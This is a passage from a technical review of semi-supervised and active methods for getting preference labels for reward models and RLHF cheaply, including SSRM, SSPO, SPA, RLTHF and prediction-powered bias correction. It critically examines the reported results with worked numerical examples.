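| Gemma-2B | 175,000 | 52.4% | 62.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 43,750 | 68.8% | 84.2% | 86.2% |
| PairRM (0.4B) | none added | 58.0% | 70.1% | not tested |

Self-training closed about three quarters of the gap to full supervision for Gemma and nearly nine tenths of it for Llama. He and colleagues started Llama from a sixteenth of the labels because a quarter left little room for improvement. Ordinary training on a quarter of the labels, about 175,000, brought Llama to 83.7%, so a fairer estimate is that self-training replaced about 131,000 of those labels, a fourfold saving rather than a sixteenfold one.

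Self-training the reward model also improved the policy trained on its labels. The researchers labelled the same pairs with Gemma reward models from before and after self-training, then used DPO to train a pretrained Gemma-2B on each set of labels. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores answers to 80 two-part questions on a ten-point scale, the policy scored 1.41 before DPO, 1.76 with labels from the earlier reward model and 2.29 with labels from the self-trained one. All three scores are very low, so it is hard to tell how much a stronger policy would gain.

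#### Does confidence track correctness?

The method depends on confident labels being right. He and colleagues checked this for Gemma by plotting its predicted probabilities against how often its predictions matched the hidden labels. Before self-training, the model was underconfident, especially in the middle range, which is safer for a filter than overconfidence. After three rounds, the model was more confident and the curve lay close to the diagonal, where 80% confidence means being right 80% of the time.

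This is good evidence that the models did not generally become confident in wrong labels. Even so, up to 46,000 of the roughly 228,000 pseudo-labels in Gemma's last round could have been wrong, if the model was right 80% of the time at the threshold and more often above it. He and colleagues do not report the actual number of errors.

A calibration curve also averages over many kinds of pairs, so a model can look reliable overall while failing on one kind. On RewardBench's Chat Hard category, Gemma was right only 36% of the time, both after its initial training and after three rounds of self-training. Guessing would have scored 50%. He and colleagues attribute this to length, since longer answers tend to win in the ordinary Chat category and shorter ones in Chat Hard. Gemma reached only 37.5% when trained on all the true labels, so self-training did not cause the problem. Self-training did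 help Llama, whose accuracy on Chat Hard rose from 41% to 59%, compared with 65% when it trained on all the labels.

#### Starting from a few hundred labels

The weakest point of SSRM, as He and colleagues acknowledge, is the first teacher model. A poor one will fill the training set with poor labels. Even their smaller labelled set contained 43,750 pairs, which would cost $43,750 to label at $1 per pair.

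Galatolo and Beloucif used only 500 labelled pairs to train a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to tell preferred from rejected answers by a language model's internal activations. They then used the probe to label up to 50,000 more pairs. With Qwen 3 0.6B, a very small model, the probe's labels matched the reference labels on 57.7% of pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, 62.1% from UltraFeedback and 75.3% from Nectar. When the same model judged the pairs from a written rubric, its choices matched the reference labels about half the time on all three datasets. A small model's activations can therefore contain information about answer quality that is missing from its judgements.

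The probe's accuracy of about 60% on the Anthropic data was well short of what is possible, since Anthropic's own reward models reached about 72% on the helpfulness part. Galatolo and Beloucif suggest instead that this is close to the ceiling, because people agree on only 63% of the data. Even with these imperfect labels, policies trained with DPO consistently beat policies trained directly on the 500 original pairs.

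### SSPO: labelling answers that nobody compared

SSRM needs two answers to each unlabelled prompt. Many organisations instead have datasets with one answer per prompt, such as supervised fine-tuning examples. Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization (SSPO), which Lee and colleagues at Yonsei University presented at ICLR 2026, marks each of these answers as good or bad without comparing it with another.

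The method has no separate reward model. The policy's own probabilities supply the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens (words or word pieces) in the answer, so the reward is $\beta$ times the average log-probability per token. With $\beta = 10$, as in the experiments, an answer with an average of −0.9 gets a reward of −9. On labelled pairs, training uses a method called SimPO, which applies a Bradley-Terry loss to raise the winner's reward above the loser's by a required margin.

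For an unlabelled answer, Lee and colleagues imagine an opponent whose reward lies exactly at a threshold $\delta$. An answer with a higher reward counts as a winner and any other answer as a loser. The best threshold is the one that makes the fewest mistakes, measured by the misclassification risk:

$$R(\delta) = P(s=1)\int_{-\infty}^{\delta} p(r \mid s=1)\,dr \;+\; P(s=0)\int_{\delta}^{\infty} p(r \mid s=0)\,dr$$

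The label $s$ is 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one, and $p(r \mid s)$ is the distribution of rewards within each group. The first term is the probability that a good answer falls below the threshold, and the second is the probability that a bad one lands above it. Suppose that good and bad answers are equally common and that their rewards are normally distributed, with means of 1 for good answers and 0 for bad ones and a standard deviation of 1 for both. The best threshold is then 0.5, and it mislabels 31% of answers. If the means are 2 apart, the best threshold mislabels 16%.

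The true distributions are unknown, so SSPO estimates them from the labelled pairs with kernel density estimation. For winners, the estimate is

$$\hat{p}_w(r) = \frac{1}{n_L h}\sum_{j=1}^{n_L} K\!\left(\frac{r - r_j}{h}\right)$$

where $n_L$ is the number of labelled pairs, $r_j$ is the reward of the $j$th winner, $K$ is a bell curve and $h$ sets its width. In other words, the method draws a small bell curve around each winner's reward and averages the curves, then does the same for the losers. A numerical search finds the threshold with the lowest estimated risk.

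In practice, the program re-estimates the threshold at every training step using only the labelled pairs in the current batch. Because a few pairs give an unstable estimate, the new threshold is 95% of the old one plus 5% of the batch's estimate. The program also rescales the rewards by a running mean and standard deviation, since the rewards shift as the policy learns.

An unlabelled answer then adds $-\log\sigma(r-\delta)$ to the loss if it is a pseudo-winner and $-\log\sigma(\delta-r)$ if it is a pseudo-loser, multiplied by an assumed prior probability, normally 0.5. Unlike SSRM, SSPO discards nothing. The training signal is strongest for answers near the threshold, whose pseudo-labels are least certain. For a pseudo-winner, its strength is $\sigma(\delta - r)$, which is 0.5 at the threshold and only 0.12 for an answer that lies 2 above it. Lee and colleagues write that answers far above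 the threshold receive a strong signal, but this contradicts their own gradient formula.

A schedule limits the harm this can do early in training:

$$\mathcal{L} = \gamma R_L + (1-\gamma)R_U, \qquad \gamma = \max\{\gamma_{\min},\, e^{-\lambda\tau}\}$$

$R_L$ is the loss on labelled pairs, $R_U$ is the loss on unlabelled answers, and $\tau$ is the number of training steps. At first almost all the weight is on the labelled pairs. With $\lambda = 0.001$, the value for Mistral-7B, $\gamma$ is 0.90 after 100 steps and 0.37 after 1,000. $\gamma$ never falls below the labelled pairs' share of the data, which is about 0.03 for 611 pairs and 20,786 unlabelled answers. The schedule made little difference to Mistral's final length-controlled win rate, which was 26.7% with it and 26.0% with $\gamma$ fixed at 0.5.

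#### What Theorem 1 requires

Lee and colleagues justify the threshold with a theorem. It assumes that the rewards of winners and losers have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. If the two groups have the same spread $\sigma$, and the threshold lies at a distance $t$ from each group's average, then it separates every labelled winner from every labelled loser with probability at least $1-\alpha$, provided that

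$$2\, n_L\, e^{-t^2/2\sigma^2} \le \alpha$$

For 611 pairs and a 5% chance of failure, $t$ must be at least $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1222/0.05)}$, or about $4.5\sigma$, so the two averages must be about nine standard deviations apart. The theorem's bound is conservative, but an exact calculation for normal distributions still gives nearly eight.

Real rewards are much less well separated. If a reward model orders 75% of pairs correctly, and its rewards are normal and independent, the average rewards of winners and losers are about one standard deviation apart, and the best threshold mislabels about 32% of answers. Lee and colleagues' plots of an SSPO run on business data also show the rewards of winners and losers overlapping substantially early in training, at step 100, though they separate later.

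Collecting more labels makes the condition harder to meet, because the threshold has to separate every winner from every loser. With 6,113 pairs, the two groups' average rewards have to be ten standard deviations apart. Lee and colleagues fairly call the theorem a "conceptual foundation". It shows that a threshold works when rewards are already almost perfectly separated, but we can infer little from it about pseudo-labels in an ordinary training run.

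A single threshold for all prompts may also mark predictable answers as good and unusual ones as bad, a problem that pairwise comparisons avoid. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't make rewards comparable across prompts. An arithmetic answer is more predictable than a poem, so its average log-probability will usually be higher whatever its quality.

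### What SSPO achieved with 611 pairs

The main experiments used 1% or 10% of UltraFeedback as labelled data, with 20,786 unlabelled answers from UltraChat, a collection of example conversations for supervised fine-tuning. The main comparison method was SPA, which Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Spread Preference Annotation*. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares answers to 805 prompts with those of a GPT-4 model. All the results come from Lee and colleagues:

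| Method | Mistral-7B, 1% | Mistral-7B, 10% | Llama-3-8B, 1% | Llama-3-8B, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 17.0% | 18.0% | 12.1% | 13.0% |
| SSRM | 14.9% | 16.2% | 14.9% | 15.1% |
| SPA | 18.2% | 19.1% | 13.4% | 14.5% |
| SSPO | 26.7% | 30.0% | 15.0% | 20.7% |
| DPO + SFT on the unlabelled answers | 26.5% | 29.5% | not tested | not tested |

For Mistral, SSPO with 611 labelled pairs beat SPA by 8.5 percentage points and matched SPA trained on all 61,135 pairs, which reached 26.2%. Each training pass over the data took under three hours on two ordinary workstation GPUs.

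With Llama-3-8B, SSPO showed almost no benefit at 1%. Another table in the paper gives its result as 14.8% instead of 15.0%, which would put it just below SSRM. At 10%, SSPO was clearly ahead. But Kim and colleagues measured 21.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct before any preference training, which is higher than every Llama result in the table. The two groups may have used different settings, so this does not prove that training made the model worse, but it is unclear whether any of these methods improved it.

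MT-Bench scores hardly changed. With 1% of the labels, Mistral scored 7.6 with DPO and 7.7 with SSPO, and Llama scored 8.0 with both. Any improvement in answer quality could be too small for MT-Bench to detect, or limited to the kind of prompt that AlpacaEval contains.

### What the unlabelled answers contribute

The last row of the table comes from an appendix and makes SSPO's main result look weaker. Lee and colleagues ran ordinary DPO on the labelled pairs and ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the same UltraChat answers, treating every answer as a good example. With 611 labelled pairs, this reached a win rate of 26.5%, against 26.7% for SSPO. On 805 prompts, a win rate near 27% has a standard error of roughly 1.6 points, so the difference is far too small to show that SSPO is better.

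Nearly all of the advantage over plain DPO thus came from having the extra answers rather than from deciding which were good. A comparison with SimPO, whose loss SSPO uses for its labelled pairs, gives slightly more support for pseudo-labelling. SimPO with supervised fine-tuning reached 25.1% at 1% and 27.3% at 10%, which is 1.6 and 2.7 points below SSPO. Pseudo-labelling may therefore help a little, but the experiments do not establish this.

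The paper's example of a successful answer fits this reading. A user asks how to sew a button on a shirt. One unlabelled answer in UltraChat covers the same task with a list of materials and numbered steps, and the SSPO model's answer has a similar format. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate a good answer to nearly the same question, and it requires no pseudo-label.

A toy experiment in the same paper raises the question more sharply. Each prompt is a list of ten random words, the shortest word is the right answer and the longest is the wrong one. GPT-2-small, an early language model, trained on 10, 50 or 100 labelled pairs, and SSPO also had 1,000 unlabelled answers. In one version, the researchers flipped half of the labels:

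| Method | 10 pairs | 50 pairs | 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, correct labels | 74.3% | 77.7% | 84.6% |
| SSPO, correct labels | 84.1% | 87.9% | 96.0% |
| DPO, half flipped | 57.1% | 56.7% | 55.4% |
| SSPO, half flipped | 75.7% | 65.6% | 56.3% |

When exactly half the labels are wrong, the labelled set contains no information about whether short or long words are better, so the 75.7% accuracy in the last row must come from another source. Accuracy also falls as the number of useless labels rises, as one would expect if they were diluting a signal from that source. Lee and colleagues instead interpret the last row as robustness to noise.

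The most obvious explanation is that most of the unlabelled answers were short words, and the model could have learned to prefer short words by imitating them, but the paper does not state how many were short and how many were long. GPT-2 may also have found short words more probable from the start, and SSPO would then have reinforced that preference. Or the researchers' choice of settings and stopping point may have let in information from correctly labelled validation data. Repeating the test with equal numbers of short and long unlabelled words would separate these explanations.

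The saving in the main experiment is real for a developer who already has 20,000 good answers. But crediting it to 611 labels alone is misleading, because a person or a stronger model had to write those answers. A developer who has them should probably try supervised fine-tuning on them first. SSPO's way of telling good answers from bad would matter more if the answers varied in quality, which the UltraChat experiments do not test.

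### SPA: using the policy's own implicit reward

SPA needs new prompts but no existing answers to them. It begins by training the policy with DPO on a small labelled set, which was 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs in the main experiment. The policy then writes two answers to each new prompt and labels them itself, using the implicit reward that DPO defines:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_{i-1}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{init}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_{i-1}(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{init}}(y_2 \mid x)}\right)$$

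Here $\pi_{i-1}$ is the policy from the previous round and $\pi_{\mathrm{init}}$ is the model before any preference training. The winner is the answer whose probability has risen more during preference training. If the log-ratios are 3 and 1, and $\beta = 0.1$, the first answer's probability of winning is only $\sigma(0.2)$, or 55%, but SPA still labels it the winner. The policy trains on these labels and the cycle repeats. The three rounds use 8,000, 20,000 and 30,000 new prompts.

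To reduce the effect of wrong labels, SPA softens the 10% of labels in which the model is least confident, so that the chosen answer counts as the winner with a weight of 0.9 instead of 1. It measures confidence with an extrapolated model, which exaggerates the changes that training has made so far. These corrections raised the length-controlled win rate only slightly, from 14.4% to 15.4%.

DPO on the 2,000 pairs raised a fine-tuned Mistral model's score from 7.6% to 9.0%, while SPA raised it to 15.4%. Zephyr-7B-β, which has the same base model and was trained on all of UltraFeedback's labels, scored 11.8%. When Kim and colleagues replaced the policy's own labels with labels from PairRM, the score was 11.9%. They suspect that PairRM became less reliable as the policy's answers grew less similar to those PairRM was trained on, whereas the policy's implicit reward changed along with its answers.

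SPA still did better with more seed labels. After two rounds, it reached 10.4% with about 500 labels, 16.2% with 2,000 and 18.5% with 6,000. DPO alone reached 11.4% with 6,000, so SPA did nearly as well with about a twelfth of the labels.

Part of SPA's gain seems to come from length. The DPO model's raw win rate was 7.7%, below its length-controlled rate, but SPA's was 21.1%, well above its length-controlled rate. Between the second and third rounds, SPA's raw rate rose from 19.9% to 21.1% while its length-controlled rate fell from 16.2% to 15.4%. The policy may have begun to reinforce its own bias towards long answers. The drop could also be chance, since the length-controlled rate varied between 13.8% and 16.4% depending on which 2,000 pairs the researchers started from.

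### GRAM-R² and SAVE: reasons and moving thresholds

Self-training can also help a reward model that already has plenty of labels. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) used it in *GRAM-R²* to train a reward model that generates reasons before choosing an answer. Human-written reasons are expensive, so they trained a separate model on 40,500 annotated examples from HelpSteer3 to explain a given preference label. They then used this model to generate reasons for a million labelled pairs and trained the reward model on the results.

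In each of three further rounds, the reward model labelled up to half a million new pairs and the explaining model wrote explanations for those labels. To keep errors from spreading, the researchers took a majority vote over several predictions, dropped labels with low confidence and removed badly formed explanations. A wrong label can still pass these checks, and it will come with a plausible explanation because the explaining model writes an argument for whichever answer it is told won.

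With Llama-3.1-8B, the finished model scored 85.7% on RM-Bench, against 79.2% for a generative reward model trained on the same labelled data without reasons. That comparison combines the effects of the reasons and the unlabelled pairs, but in a separate test, accuracy generally rose as the researchers added unlabelled pairs. GRAM-R² starts with a million labels, however, so it helps developers get more from a large labelled set and offers little to those who have only a small one.

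SAVE, introduced in *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), creates pseudo-labels during reinforcement learning. The policy generates several answers to each prompt, and the reward model scores them. A second output of the reward model predicts the average score for that prompt. Answers that score above this prediction are labelled good and those below it bad, and the reward model is trained to push the two groups' scores further apart. Because each prompt has its own threshold, SAVE avoids the problem SSPO has with a single threshold.

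Early in training, SAVE ignores answers close to the anchor and gradually includes them later. It also skips a prompt if all the remaining answers are on the same side of the anchor. The starting reward model, a 3-billion-parameter Skywork model, averaged 76.0% on six test sets. SAVE raised this to 77.3% with one policy and 76.7% with another, while further training on UltraFeedback's existing labels gave 76.4%. The gains are small, but they carried over to a new policy, whose length-controlled win rate was 54.2% with the improved reward model and 51.7% with the original.

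Accuracy depended heavily on the choice of anchor, and fell to about 69% when the actual average score of each group replaced the learned prediction. A likely reason is that some answers always lie above their group's average and others below it, so the reward model has to separate them even when they are equally good. With a learned anchor, a whole group can fall on one side and drop out.

Wang, Wu and colleagues argue that the policy helps by finding answers that the reward model scores wrongly. But the reward model also labels those answers. If it overrates one, that answer scores above the anchor and training raises its score further, unless what the reward model learns from other answers lowers it.

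## Choosing which comparisons people should label

A person can correct a reward model that overrates an answer only after seeing a pair that contains that answer. A developer with 100,000 unlabelled pairs and money for 5,000 human labels therefore has to choose which pairs people see.

Labelling some pairs provides almost no information. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute et al., 2026) gives the example of a prompt asking whether a comment about water-rich foods is positive or negative. A choice between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." is worthless, while a choice between "positive" and "Neutral" is informative. Many other pairs have an obvious winner that a judge model would also pick, so a human label is worth more where the judge would be wrong. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) finds that people often disagree because their perspectives differ, and in those cases another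 label may only record another opinion.

Nobody knows in advance which pairs are which, so selection methods rely on a model's estimate.

### RLTHF: looking for a judge's mistakes

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, use a reward model to find pairs that a judge has probably mislabelled. GPT-4o first labels every pair, and a reward model trains on those labels. The researchers then compute, for each pair,

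$$\Delta = \hat r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - \hat r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})$$

where GPT-4o's label determines which answer counts as chosen. If $\Delta$ is large and positive, the reward model strongly agrees with the label. If it is negative, the reward model prefers the answer that GPT-4o rejected, even though it trained on that label. This happens when a label conflicts with patterns in the rest of the data, which makes it more likely to be a mistake.

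Sorting the pairs by $\Delta$ gives a falling curve. The researchers mark two points where its slope changes sharply, the "elbow" on the left and the "knee" on the right. Labels to the left of the elbow are mostly correct, and those to the right of the knee are the most doubtful. The method handles the most extreme cases without human input. If the elbow lies at $\Delta = 3$, it flips every label with $\Delta$ below −3, and people start labelling from there.

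The reward model then retrains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the AI labels that lie well to the left of the knee. The cycle runs on a random quarter of the dataset. In each round, people label 4% of that quarter, or 1% of the full dataset. The final reward model then labels the full dataset.

This took human labels for 6% of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data (about 9,700 pairs) and 7% of the TL;DR summaries (about 6,500). Pairwise accuracy rose from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6% on the Anthropic data, and from 78.8% to 88.0% on the summaries. Xu and colleagues also trained policies with DPO on each set of labels, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared their answers with those of the SFT model:

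| Labels used for DPO | Win rate, Anthropic data | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| AI, plus people on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| AI, plus people on targeted pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| "Human" only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

With 4,000 test prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so the lead over all-human labels is only about twice what chance would typically produce.

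The "human" labels came from existing datasets rather than new annotators, as in most such studies. Before the experiment, the researchers trained a reward model on all the original human labels and flipped every label that conflicted with its predictions. This changed 25% of the labels in the Anthropic data and 20% in the summary data. They argue that many of the original labels were wrong, and that people would make fewer mistakes if they had fewer pairs to judge. DPO on the Anthropic data worked better with the flipped labels, winning 55.7% of comparisons, compared with 51.0% with the original labels.

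But labels that already agree with one reward model are easier for another to learn, so an accuracy of 89.6%, compared with about 72% for Anthropic's reward models on the original helpfulness labels, partly measures agreement between two reward models. A developer who can afford only 6% of the labels also wouldn't have the full set needed to clean them.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from choosing the right pairs. In a separate test on the Anthropic data, with initial labels from the weaker GPT-4o mini, the full method raised accuracy from 75.0% to 87.7% in five rounds. When the researchers kept the targeted human labels but neither repeated them nor left out doubtful AI labels, accuracy reached only 75.8%. With no human labels, it reached 75.7%. Targeting achieved almost nothing without the other two steps, and neither step appears in the paper's description of the random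 baseline. A fairer test would use both steps with randomly chosen human labels.

### Using other models to find the errors

RLTHF's reward model learns from the judge whose errors it is meant to find. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, use separate models for the check. A small model, Qwen3-4B, predicts which answer a particular person would prefer, given a profile of that person. Three other models make the same prediction, and their average stands in for the unknown truth. The expected squared error of the small model's label is then

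$$s = \mu(1-p)^2 + (1-\mu)p^2$$

where $p$ is the small model's probability that the person prefers the first answer and $\mu$ is the other models' average. If $p = 0.9$ and $\mu = 0.2$, $s$ is 0.65. If both are 0.5, $s$ is 0.25. A confident label that the other models contradict therefore goes to a person before an uncertain one, whereas a rule based on the small model's own doubt would do the opposite.

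The method can also give priority to comparisons from people whose preferences the current labels represent badly. In one of the main settings, a comparison from someone whose labels have an accuracy score of 0.7 gets about 2.5 times the weight of an equally doubtful one from someone at 0.9. In that setting, with extra weight for a designated group as well, human labels on 20% of comparisons closed 75% to 86% of the gap between training on AI labels alone and training on the true labels alone. The trained policies also predicted preferences better than policies trained with the same number of labels chosen at random or by the small model's uncertainty. The preferences in these training experiments were synthetic, so the results do not show how well the method finds errors about real people's preferences.

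### Picking the most informative pair

Active selection does not need a judge's labels. It asks people about the pairs that should teach the reward model most, and a common rule is to choose those whose outcome is hardest to predict. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, measure this by

$$I = p(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability that the first item wins. It is 0.25 for an even match and 0.09 when one side has a 90% chance. Their method, Swiss InfoGain, takes its name from Swiss chess tournaments, in which players meet opponents with similar scores. The first round pairs items at random. After each round, the program updates every item's rating and gives priority to the pairs with the highest $I$.

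Swiss InfoGain was tested on 100 simulated items with hidden quality scores, and judged by the correlation between estimated and true scores. In a test meant to limit most methods to about 550 comparisons, it beat both random pairs and a round-robin of all 4,950 possible pairs, which reached a correlation of about 0.96. In a second test, Swiss InfoGain used just under 2,500 comparisons on average, and random pairs needed more than 17,500 to overtake it, a saving of about 86%. The two accounts of Swiss InfoGain's budget are inconsistent, so its advantage at a strictly fixed number of labels is uncertain.

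The simulation involved no people and no language model, and it suits a tournament better than most preference data does. Any two of its 100 items could be compared, and the 17,500 random comparisons covered each possible pair three or four times on average. Preference datasets usually contain a few answers to each of many thousands of prompts, and comparing answers to different prompts makes little sense.

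The rule also does not distinguish between a model that has not learned enough and people who are evenly divided, since either can lead to a prediction of 50%. Asghari and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, separate the two cases with an ensemble of 100 small networks on top of one reward model. If all 100 predict 50%, their predictions have zero variance, and another label would probably change them little. If half predict 90% and half predict 10%, the average is still 50%, but the variance is 0.16. For each prompt, the policy writes 16 answers, and the rater compares the pair with the highest variance.

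This method matched ordinary RLHF trained on 200,000 choices while using fewer than 20,000. Part of the gain came from updating the policy and reward model after every batch of 64 choices, since a version that made the same frequent updates but used random pairs also did much better than ordinary RLHF. The "human" choices came from a simulator, a Gemini-based reward model trained on real human feedback, and the same simulator judged the finished policies. It chose answers according to the Bradley-Terry formula that the learning algorithm assumes, so real raters would probably be harder to learn from. The paper's thousandfold saving at one million choices is an extrapolation.

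Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that a large uncertainty doesn't matter if the winner is already clear. Their rule selects the pair with the largest

$$D - |\hat\Delta|$$

where $\hat\Delta$ is the estimated reward difference and $D$ is the margin of error. A difference of 2.0 ± 1.5 gives −0.5, because even the low end of the range favours the same answer. A difference of 0.2 ± 0.8 gives 0.6, so people label that pair first. On Anthropic's original human labels, the rule gave higher accuracy than random selection and four other methods, averaged over 50 runs. This is better evidence than a simulation, but the reward model was only a linear layer on top of a frozen 2-billion-parameter model. Zhao and Jun leave open how much the finished policy would gain.

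Near-ties can also use up a labelling budget. If people split 52 to 48 on a pair, it takes around 2,500 independent labels to distinguish that from an even split, and it hardly matters which response is preferred. *ActiveDPO* (2025), which proposes a selection method for DPO, predicts that different selection methods will perform similarly on very noisy datasets.

### When random choice does as well

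Random selection costs nothing and covers the whole pool, and it is a stronger competitor than it looks. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, had 30 models answer the UltraFeedback prompts, then used different rules to pick two answers per prompt. A judge model labelled the pairs, and the researchers trained a policy with DPO and a separate reward model on each resulting dataset. The table gives the gains over the starting model, in percentage points:

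| How the rule picks two answers | Policy, mean of four benchmarks | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Greatest uncertainty about the winner (InfoMax) | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two probable best answers (DTS) | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| A probable best and a probable worst (DRTS) | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Largest plausible quality gap (DeltaUCB) | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| A large Qwen model's answer over a tiny one's (DeltaQwen) | 13.7 | 10.0 |

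Choosing the most uncertain pairs produced a worse policy than choosing pairs at random, while choosing pairs with a large predicted gap nearly tripled the gain. Training on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by the two gap-based rules gave better results than training on 60,000 random pairs. Melikidze and colleagues explain that pairs with a clear difference give DPO a less noisy signal than pairs of two good answers.

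This weakens the case for spending human labels on hard pairs, at least for DPO. The most useful pairs were those with a clear winner, which a judge model can probably label by itself. DeltaQwen used no judge and assumed that the 32-billion-parameter model's answer was better than the 0.6-billion one's. It gave the best policy but by far the worst reward model, so the right choice of pairs also depends on whether they will train a policy or a reward model.

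*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no such gain when the policy supplied its own answers during training. The selection rule picked the prompts on which the policy was most uncertain, then the answer pairs with the largest gap in DPO's implicit reward. Across four models of up to 7 billion parameters and several judges, it did not consistently improve win rate over random pairs, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. Active selection did help when training was unstable. In one set of runs with Gemma-2B, scores on general benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 points under random selection because some runs collapsed, but did not fall under active selection.

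Both studies tested rules that select comparisons with large gaps, but only one found a benefit. A likely reason is that 30 different models produce some very good and some very bad answers, while answers from a single policy are more alike and leave less to choose from. Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule, so others might do better.

None of these experiments paid people for new labels, but *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a project that did. Fewer than 20 trained annotators worked on it for about nine months. They fully verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, only a couple of percent of the total, and an automatic process curated tens of millions more. At one minute per pair, verifying 500,000 pairs would take more than 8,000 hours. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the starting data barely helped, while adding curated pairs brought steady gains. This comparison supports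 careful curation, but it doesn't test whether people labelled the right pairs.

### Errors that never reach a person

Sending people the pairs a model is unsure about works only if the model tends to be wrong on those pairs, which is often the case. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests a judge called JEV, whose verdict stands if its confidence is high enough, while other items go to a stronger model. On most tasks, JEV's low confidence identified its errors. On JudgeBench, a test set for judges, GPT-6 corrected 60 of JEV's 75 errors. But it got the other 20% wrong, compared with only about 3% of the items JEV judged correctly, so the two models' errors were far from independent.

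The overlap was much greater among confident errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases in which JEV was confident but disagreed with the reference label. In 82 of them, the median verdict of three stronger models matched JEV's. Some of those reference labels may be wrong. Where the labels are right, neither JEV's confidence nor a second opinion from the stronger models would have revealed the errors in those 82 cases.

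Repeated checks can make this worse. *JABER* (Yang, Liwang and colleagues, 2026) shows this for judges with a shared bias. Suppose that a label has a 70% chance of being right, and that each judge approves 80% of right labels and 30% of wrong ones. If two judges approve the label independently, the chance rises to 94%. But if both judges always approve labels that favour the longer answer, and this label does, their approvals add no information and the chance stays at 70%. A system that assumes the judges are independent would still calculate 94%, so it would accept the label and never send it to a person.

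RLTHF has the same weakness. If GPT-4o consistently preferred longer answers, the reward model would learn the same preference, and the wrong labels would be among the most trusted. Where GPT-4o had correctly chosen a much shorter answer, $\Delta$ could be so negative that the method would flip the label automatically. Xu and colleagues have people check a sample of the trusted labels, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data, at most about 160 pairs from the Anthropic set. If 5% of the trusted labels were wrong, that sample would contain about eight errors, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary disagreement between people.

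A developer can guard against this by reserving some human labels for pairs chosen at random, including those on which every model is confident. Suppose a judge is confident about 7,000 of 10,000 pairs and wrong about 500 of those. Using 3,000 human labels on the uncertain pairs would leave all 500 errors uncorrected. Moving 300 of those labels to randomly chosen confident pairs would uncover about 21 errors. That is too few to repair the dataset directly, but if nearly all of them favour the longer answer, the developer can see that the judge is biased towards longer answers. Statistical correction methods use random human samples to measure this kind of bias.

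## Correcting biased AI labels with a small human sample

If people label a random sample of the pairs that an AI judge has labelled, the average difference between the two sets of labels estimates the judge's bias. A developer can subtract that bias from an average over all the judge's labels, without knowing whether it comes from answer length, position or something else. Survey statisticians were already using such corrections in the 1970s. Angelopoulos and colleagues adapted the idea to machine-learning predictions in 2023 and called it prediction-powered inference.

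### Correcting an average

Suppose a developer wants to know how often people would prefer a new policy's answer, A, to an old policy's answer, B. A judge labels 10,000 pairs and prefers A in 70% of them. People and the judge both label another 200 pairs, drawn at random from the same pool. On these, the judge prefers A 68% of the time and people prefer it 60% of the time. The judge seems to overstate A's share by 8 points, so the corrected estimate is 70% − 8% = 62%. In symbols,

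$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde s_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(s_j - \tilde s_j\big)$$

where $\tilde s$ is 1 if the judge prefers A and 0 otherwise, $s$ is the same for people, $N$ is 10,000 and $n$ is 200. The first sum is the judge's average and the second is the correction. Because the 200 pairs are a random sample, the estimate is unbiased, which means that it would be right on average if the developer repeated the procedure many times.

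People's own figure of 60% is unbiased too, so the correction is only worth making if it gives a more precise estimate. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, give its variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde s)}{N} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde s - s)}{n}$$

With 10,000 judge labels, the first term is tiny. The second depends on how often the judge and people disagree. Suppose only the judge prefers A in 14% of pairs and only people do in 6%, so they disagree on 20%. The variance of $\tilde s - s$ is then $0.20 - 0.08^2$, or about 0.19, compared with $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$ for the human labels alone. The standard error falls from 3.5 percentage points to 3.1, which would otherwise take about 240 human labels instead of 200.

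A different weighting does better. The corrected estimate can also be written as 60% + (70% − 68%). Read this way, it starts from the human figure and adds 2 points, because the judge's labels suggest that the 200 pairs contained slightly too few in which A was better. A judge that is often wrong is weak evidence of this, so the developer should add only part of the 2 points. The best fraction is

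$$\lambda^* = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s,\tilde s)}{(1+n/N)\,\mathrm{Var}(\tilde s)}$$

which is about 0.59 here. The estimate becomes 61.2%, its standard error falls to 2.8 points, and the 200 labels do the work of about 300.

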